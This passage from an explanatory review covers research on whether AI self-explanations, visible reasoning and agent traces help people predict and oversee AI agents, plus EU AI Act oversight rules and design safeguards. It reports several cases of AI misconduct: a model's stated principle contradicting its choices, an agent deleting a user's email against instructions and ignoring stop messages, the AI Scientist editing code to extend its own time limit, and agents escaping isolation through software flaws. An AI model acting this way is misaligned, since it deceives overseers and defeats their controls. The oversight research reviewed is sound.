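| Old newsletter | Archives it | Archive (right) | Archive (right) |
| New newsletter | Archives it | Archive (right) | Keep (wrong) |
| Old message from a colleague the user answers | Keeps it | Keep (right) | Archive (wrong) |
| New message from the same colleague | Keeps it | Keep (right) | Keep (right) |
| Old receipt from a shop | Archives it | Keep (wrong) | Archive (right) |

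The user gets four out of five right without the explanation (80%) and three out of five with it (60%), so the explanation lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. An accurate explanation would have let the user get all five right, 20 points more than with no explanation.

The strongest evidence in favor of self-explanations uses a version of this test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected their explanations. Five other AI models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without its explanation. The researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

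normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

In the email example, the accurate explanation would score 1 and the false one −1. The 18 models' explanations scored between 0.11 and 0.37 on average, so the best model's explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. These scores are good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide.

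Mayne and colleagues call between 5% and 15% of the explanations highly misleading, because all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The men died both times, so the stated principle does not explain its choices.

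Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The substitutes worked nearly as well, with normalized gain falling from 0.36 to 0.32 for the GPT-5 family and from 0.30 to 0.28 for Claude 4.5. The originals' small advantage suggests some self-knowledge. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could supply, which fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that self-descriptions are mostly generic. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because an explanation of one decision can help with a very similar case even if the model can't forecast its own behavior across many situations.

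People seem to benefit much less from these explanations than AI predictors do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth tested 28 volunteers with yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Each volunteer saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a reworded or altered version. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. The test used 50 questions, each with seven follow-ups.

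Prediction accuracy rose from 61.4% without the explanations to 63.4% with them (the separate results for the seven kinds of follow-up average 63.6%). Guessing would give 50%. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With about 700 predictions in each phase, the gain in accuracy amounts to about 15 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. Some of it may also have come from having another look, since the explanations came in the second phase.

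The volunteers' comments show when explanations helped or hurt their predictions of GPT-4's answers. One explanation mentioned a program that gives free or cheap lunches to eligible students. That fact also answered the next question, and a volunteer correctly reasoned that GPT-4 would say few students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

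Hong and Roth gave the same task to two AI judges, whose accuracy rose by about 15 and 31 points. The AI judges could decline to guess, so the comparison with people is rough. The judges also agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time. The larger gains that Mayne and colleagues measured with AI predictors may therefore not apply to users.

When people's confidence rises faster than their accuracy, they may have what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. They think they understand how something works until they have to explain it or use their understanding. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues found this illusion among people without technical training who had read explanations of an AI's individual predictions. These people rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. Users of the music recommender AuPair had likewise become more confident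 over five days without learning more about it. An agent's user may never have their understanding tested, so the illusion could last.

### What people read into visible thinking

Many chatbots show some "thinking" before they answer, and people draw conclusions from it that are unrelated to whether the answer is right. For *Watching AI Think* (2026), Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues had 234 people in the US describe a bad habit and a difficult feeling to a chatbot, which gave a short suggestion about each. Some participants first saw a thinking statement about being supportive and non-judgmental, others saw one promising reliable knowledge and expert guidance, and the rest saw none.

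A language model wrote the statements on instructions to sound either caring or expert; they were not reasoning traces. The instructions for writing the suggestion were the same for everyone. Even so, people who saw the caring statements rated the chatbot warmer than those who saw none (4.71 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale). Those who saw the expert statements gave higher ratings for understanding and trust (71.6 against 61.7 out of 100). Ratings of competence did not differ reliably.

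One participant said the display "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources", although it had shown only an intention to use them. Another came to trust that the chatbot "was taking its time to answer me seriously", but the panel stayed on screen for five seconds regardless of the problem. The group without visible thinking didn't have this wait, which may account for some of its lower ratings. The wait can't explain why the two kinds of statement had different effects.

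Cox and colleagues gave no one bad advice, so they could not test whether people would notice it. Their results show only that the display can raise trust without adding anything that would help people judge the suggestion. An agent that announces "I will be careful with your files" could have the same effect.

### Whether traces and plans help people catch errors

Research on earlier AI systems gave mixed evidence that explanations help people judge an AI's answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), which Palod and colleagues cite, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce this overreliance when they made a hard answer much easier to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026),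 Lim, Shin and Hong infer that people verify an answer only when the effort is low enough.

When an agent that books travel says "I compared 40 flights and this was the best," the user would have to do a lot of work to check the claim. If it instead says "This one lands at 1:10, and your meeting is at 3:00," the user can check that in a few seconds, provided the airline's page and the calendar appear beside it.

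Palod and colleagues tested explanations in a setting where checking the model's answers was nearly impossible. They recruited 125 high school graduates to judge a model's answers to very hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
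|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. But in their data, people who saw a trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw no explanation, and their overall accuracy equaled that of people who saw two-sided explanations. The traces did not help people reject wrong answers, though, which matters most for oversight. People who saw two-sided explanations accepted wrong answers seven points less often than people who saw no explanation, but with only 25 people in each group, even this difference could be due to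 chance.

People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped them reject wrong answers. They found the one-sided argument helpful most often (83% of the time), and they also accepted the most wrong answers when shown it. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong. A product team that chose explanations by user ratings might well pick the most persuasive ones.

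Lim and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. Fifty people looked for errors that the researchers had planted in solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. They preferred layouts that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding and locating errors with plain step-by-step reasoning. With the layouts they preferred, they also raised more false alarms and showed high trust and little willingness to check.

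These plans were part of finished solutions, so the result is weak evidence about plans that an agent shows for approval before it acts. Such a plan gives the user a chance to prevent a mistake, and Claude Code's users reject far more plans than individual permission requests. None of these experiments measured whether people who see an agent's plan in advance catch more of its errors.

For agents, the trace is often a long record of actions mixed with commentary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants found the standard trace long and cumbersome and missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then tried summarizing it as a flowchart, as citations and as a specification, and used what they learned to build a new interface, with which people found errors faster. *Plans They Abandon, Reports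 They Author* (2026), which appears to summarize the same studies, adds that the interface improved people's confidence more than their accuracy. Faster checking is still useful because people may check more often when it is quick.

Written reasoning has harmed people's judgment in other settings as well. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants made tutoring decisions with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. They followed its wrong suggestions more when it included written reasoning, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI-generated answers and found that people were worse at spotting errors when they saw explanations written by a language model. The paper argues that helping people gather information is usually safer than recommending a decision. Both results favor showing users the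 evidence over telling them why the answer is right.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that omissions were the hardest flaws to detect in a model's reasoning, and that people who agreed with the conclusion examined the reasoning less. For example, if an agent skips an appendix when summarizing a contract, nothing in its account looks odd. A list of every page in the contract, marking the ones the agent opened, would show the omission.

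People may also overestimate how well they check an AI's work. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of oversight during programming, people could describe times when they had paid less attention to an AI's work, but they may not have recognized the lapse as it happened. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that people who had experienced a kind of agent failure rated it as more noticeable than did people who only thought it could happen. This may be partly because people can't report having experienced a failure they didn't notice.

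Better layouts could help the many software practitioners who read their agents' traces or logs. But an agent's commentary can also persuade its reader, and a human supervisor usually reads it first. Anthropic withholds the commentary from the model that reviews Claude Code's actions so that it can't persuade that model.

### A model that teaches its user

The explanations in these experiments were mostly fixed texts, which could not be adapted to a reader's misunderstandings. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should teach its user through conversation, so that the user forms a better mental model of the system. They call this agentic interpretability. The model would keep track of what the user seems to know, offer clarifications without waiting for a question, and set exercises to find gaps.

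An agent of this kind might notice that a programmer has added a password file to Git's ignore list and seems to think this hides it from the agent. It could point out that its tools can still read the file, ask the programmer to predict what would happen in two or three similar cases, and explain the ones they got wrong. Unlike a correction in a video, this one would come when the mistaken belief was about to matter.

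Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on a cooperative model. A deceptive one could teach its user something false, so they recommend other methods, such as examining a model's internal workings, where the stakes are high. They also concede that models often have little understanding of why they behave as they do. This limited self-knowledge may be the bigger problem for ordinary users. Blandfort and Pawar's evidence suggests that a model teaching from its self-description would mostly teach a flattering theory of AI assistants in general, and a model that tutors patiently could make that theory very convincing.

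Records of the agent's actions, test results and the permission rules that the software enforces would be better material for teaching users about the agent. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behavior better after seeing their past results, but a different model given the same record did at least as well. The tutor could therefore be a different model, which would also avoid asking the agent to report on its own faults.

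Kim and colleagues suggest testing the method by counterfactual simulatability, or whether people can predict what the system will do in new cases. A user might read 20 new requests and predict for each whether the agent would act, ask first or refuse. The researchers would then run the agent on the same requests to check the predictions. They could compare a group taught by the agent with a group taught by a different model using the same records, and with a group that spent the same time reading a written guide. If the first two groups did equally well, the agent's self-knowledge would have added nothing, and if the third group did as well as them, the conversation would have added nothing either.

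People should take the test without help, and again some weeks later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) separately measured how well people judged claims during a conversation with an AI and how well they judged new claims alone. Similarly, a user who predicts an agent correctly while it is coaching them may do no better than before once the coaching stops.

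Even if people predicted the agent's actions well, they might not oversee it better. To test this, researchers would need to have the same people supervise the agent through a long task with a few harmful actions planted among many ordinary ones, then count the harmful actions they stopped and the ordinary ones they blocked by mistake.

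## Fieldwork and policy arguments on what oversight needs besides understanding

Someone who can predict an agent's actions well still needs to see what it is doing, have a way to stop it, and act before the damage is done. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, treats knowledge as one of four components of effective oversight. The table applies these components to the inbox incident, in which Summer Yue's agent deleted her email against her instructions.

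| Component | What the user needs | Yue's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A realistic idea of what the agent can do and how it fails | She was an expert on AI safety, but did not expect a large inbox to make the agent lose her instruction |
| Observation | A view of the agent's steps that the user can interpret | She could read its commands as it ran them |
| Control | Ways to limit and direct what the agent does | From her phone she could only send messages, which the agent ignored |
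| Timely intervention | A chance to stop or correct the agent before the failure grows | She had to run to the computer hosting it |

A better mental model might have led Yue to set a rule beforehand, but it would not have let her stop the deletions from her phone once they began. Passi and Singh argue that intervention depends on the other three components, but that builders focus on pause buttons and confirmation prompts because these are easier to make than a usable account of what the agent has done.

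### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh observed a team of biologists and computer scientists who test whether agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can do routine laboratory analysis in a way that scientists would accept. The team gives an agent a task, lets it run, then studies its output and logs.

In one task, the agent had to use videos of fruit flies to compare their speed with a small light on and off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed first and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly with a lot of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

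If four flies move at 8, 12, 13 and 19 millimeters a second, their average speed is 13, so an agent that looks only at the third fly gives the right answer. In the next experiment the third fly might be the slowest, and the same procedure would give a wrong answer without an error message.

These scientists knew the correct method and tested agents as part of their work, yet the output misled them, and they found the problem only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A correct mental model can give someone a reason to review those steps, but they still have to do it.

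In another task, a user may know exactly which error is possible and still miss it. The agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging in each video frame. As a first check, Ryo plots the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. But an agent may pass data between Python code, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB code, which numbers them from one. If it doesn't adjust for this, every label can shift by one frame. The code still runs, and the plot still looks plausible because the legs still alternate.

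Ryo understands this error, but he can't tell from that alone whether it has happened in a particular run. To find out, he could compare some of the labels with the video, or run the agent's code on a short clip already labeled by hand.

Passi and Singh do not count how often experts miss such errors. They also drew the four components from earlier research, so the fieldwork illustrates their framework more than it tests it.

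### Before, during and after a run

Passi and Singh divide oversight into three practices: steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing the work afterward.

Auditing is the most familiar of these, but an agent's records can be very long. Passi and Singh describe an earlier study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an answer to see the steps that produced it. This would have helped with the fruit flies if clicking on the average had shown which flies were included in it.

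Live monitoring adds time pressure because the user has to interpret the same kind of record while the agent is still acting. Passi and Singh want builders to show the few signs that reveal a failure early enough to respond. Their example is Ryo's plot of the legs. The plot is a good check, but the team used it to judge an analysis and did not watch agents live, so the fieldwork provides the least evidence about live monitoring.

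Steering includes setting limits, such as which folders an agent may open, and giving guidance on how to do the task. The team argued about how much guidance to give. A minimal prompt contained the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In one small test, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but cost more to run. More guidance also means more work for the user, who wanted to hand the task over. Telling the agent to average each fly separately might have prevented the error with the fruit flies, but somebody would have had to foresee that it needed that instruction.

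People who know agents well don't necessarily oversee them thoroughly. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the study originated. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. But they took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers choose efficient over perfect oversight. That is often sensible, since checking every line could take longer than writing the code, but a test catches only the failures its writer thought of.

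### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper combines several premises, some with much better evidence than others.

Mitchell and colleagues begin with the premise that an agent's user is overloaded, because they have to pursue their own goals while approving actions, following a changing plan and judging whether each step is safe. This premise has the best support from recent data on agents. The paper cites the developer interviews and reports of approval fatigue. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers also supports it, since the testers refused dangerous commands less often as prompts accumulated.

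They next argue that current interfaces hinder judgment. An approval prompt shows the agent's choice before the user has formed a view, which may make agreement more likely. Most of the evidence for this is also recent, but much of it comes from other kinds of AI. In experiments, people have accepted wrong suggestions from AI advice, and have preferred and trusted chatbots that agree with them. Interfaces can also improve. In one of the studies of agent traces, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster.

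The claim that reliance wears down skill rests mostly on research into older automation. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of the work, but still have to step in when something difficult happens. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris described a similar problem, in which people who only monitor a system lose track of what it is doing. Mitchell and colleagues reason that AI agents will have the same effects.

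They also cite newer data, including an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, which they take as evidence of lost skill. An EEG study found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither study involved people overseeing an agent, and lower connectivity during a task doesn't show that a skill has faded. The self-reports they cite include a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post, which can show that some people find the work dull but not how common or lasting the effects are.

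Relying on AI is also different from overseeing it. The colonoscopy and essay studies concern people who had help with their own work, whereas the slogan is that overseeing itself does the damage. To test that, researchers could follow people for several months as they supervise agents and measure whether they catch fewer planted errors than they did at the start. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call for more research on how these effects vary across workplaces.

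Their argument ends with a possible feedback loop. If a company trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's quick "yes" counts as a success. Training could then favor confident, easily skimmed plans, which would make careless approval more likely. This is plausible, but it is a prediction. Passi also co-wrote the Data & Society primer and the developer study, so the three works do not independently confirm one another.

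Some of the remedies in the position paper would be worthwhile even if the argument about lost skill were wrong. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and make sure nobody approves work they stand to benefit from. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output, much as airport security staff are shown test images of dangerous objects. An overseer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 60%. Employers could not learn this rate from a satisfaction survey or a quiz about language models. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such testing is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

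### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act has a provision on human oversight. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems
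- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar

The first three items are mostly about knowledge, so under the law, an accurate mental model is part of oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers (organizations that use high-risk systems) must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months in most cases.

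These duties cover far fewer people than the research on folk theories does. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. A recruiter whose employer uses an agent to rank applicants could therefore be an overseer under Article 14. Someone whose personal agent tidies their inbox would not be, because the legal definition of a deployer, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* quotes, excludes personal, non-professional activity, and tidying an inbox is unlike the Commission's examples. Most programmers who use coding agents probably fall outside the article too, unless they work on something the Act classes as high-risk.

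The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

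Legal researchers question how well Article 14 suits agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behavior in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of the article but defeat its purpose. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains that a person who rubber-stamps each decision is part of the process but provides no meaningful oversight. Someone who watches the process and steps in when necessary may protect people better.

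Overseers could also do more of the work in advance. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose a repeating cycle of specifying what an agent may do, running it and inspecting the results. They argue that this cycle is compatible with Article 14 but raises the question of how to divide responsibility between the provider and the deployer.

Much of the effect of oversight requirements will depend on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that an agent has a stop button, while an experiment could show whether overseers press it in time.

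### The case for better-informed users

People who want users to understand agents better could cite the fruit fly case. The agent had permission to read the data and calculate an average, so limiting its access would not have prevented the mistake. Recognizing the mistake required knowing how the laboratory averages its flies and being able to follow what the agent had done. Users also know things about what they want that no developer does, such as which of two similar names on a guest list belongs to an old friend.

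Understanding also helps people use other safeguards. A programmer who learns that Git's ignore list doesn't hide files from an agent has a reason to set a rule that does. The EU has some interest in this approach. Its amendment postponing the high-risk duties also gives the Commission and member states a greater role in promoting AI literacy, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

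The main objection is that this asks too much of people's attention. Knowledge protects users only if they apply it at the right moment, perhaps after hours of harmless requests. Approval fatigue affects even people who could explain exactly what a dangerous command does. Teaching can also fail to improve vigilance. In the writing-assistant experiment, the group given the fuller lesson accepted more faulty suggestions. Employers can at least give overseers training and time for the work. Most people with a personal agent have neither, and they probably wanted the agent to save time.

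### The case for safeguards that work whatever users believe

The alternative is to design agents so that a user's mistaken belief or lapse of attention does little harm. Suppose someone asks an agent to organize their tax documents and email any missing forms to an accountant. The table lists four safeguards that could help and the problems each would leave unsolved.

| Safeguard | What it would do here | What could still go wrong |
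|---|---|---|
| Narrow default access | Let the agent open only the tax folder and write only to the accountant | It could send the wrong form from that folder |
| An isolated environment | Have the agent reorganize a copy, away from the originals and other programs | The user could accept a bad copy, or the agent could find a way out |
| Reversible actions | Keep deleted files for 30 days and hold each email for ten minutes | Nobody might notice the mistake in time |
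| Outside audit | Have independent testers check that the other three safeguards work | The testers could miss a fault, or find it after the harm |

None of these requires the user to know what a language model is. Someone who thinks the agent would never look outside the tax folder is safe even if they are wrong about the agent, because the software stops it from opening other folders. Passi and Singh recommend related measures for organizations, including limits on which folders an agent can open, the power to revoke its credentials and a contractual right to independent assessment.

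EU law and policy also offer some support. Recital 73 of the AI Act, which explains the purpose of the oversight rules, calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, where appropriate (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*). DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, two groups of the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers called for stronger safeguards where AI is highly autonomous or its effects are hard to reverse, and for independent capacity to evaluate models.

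A constraint works only if the agent can't change it. Passi and Singh recount a test of the AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. If a separate program had enforced the limit, the edit would have had no effect.

Isolation can fail too, because an agent may be able to get out by exploiting a flaw in the software that isolates it. Mitchell and colleagues list exploiting software vulnerabilities among the risks of agents, and cite the evaluator METR's August 2026 investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A user who trusts the word "isolated" also has a folk theory, and only someone with access to the system can check it, which is a strong reason for outside audits.

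The objection to relying on such safeguards is that somebody else has to decide what the user wanted. Holding each email for ten minutes suits most people, but not someone answering an offer that expires in five. An agent confined to the tax folder can't find a missing form in the downloads folder, although the user would have let it look there. In Yan's experiment, blocking everything the automated reviewer flagged would have stopped the ride to the airport as well as the overreach.

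If users can change the defaults, their beliefs again shape what the agent is allowed to do, as when programmers allow every Python command without realizing how much that permits. If they can't, the company decides for them. A company that fears lawsuits may block useful actions, while one that wants its agent to look capable may allow risky ones. Passi and Singh point out that people who use agents hand over discretion about how to do a task as well as the actions themselves. Narrow limits leave an agent fewer actions to choose from, but someone still has to judge which of them the user would want.

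The objection is weaker for some actions than for others. Few people would want an agent to erase their only copy of a file without asking, so a default that keeps a backup overrides hardly anyone's wishes. People differ much more about which emails an agent may answer or how much it may spend. An employer can settle such questions with staff who know the work, and appoint someone to change limits that get in the way. Someone using a personal agent usually has only the provider's defaults and a settings page.
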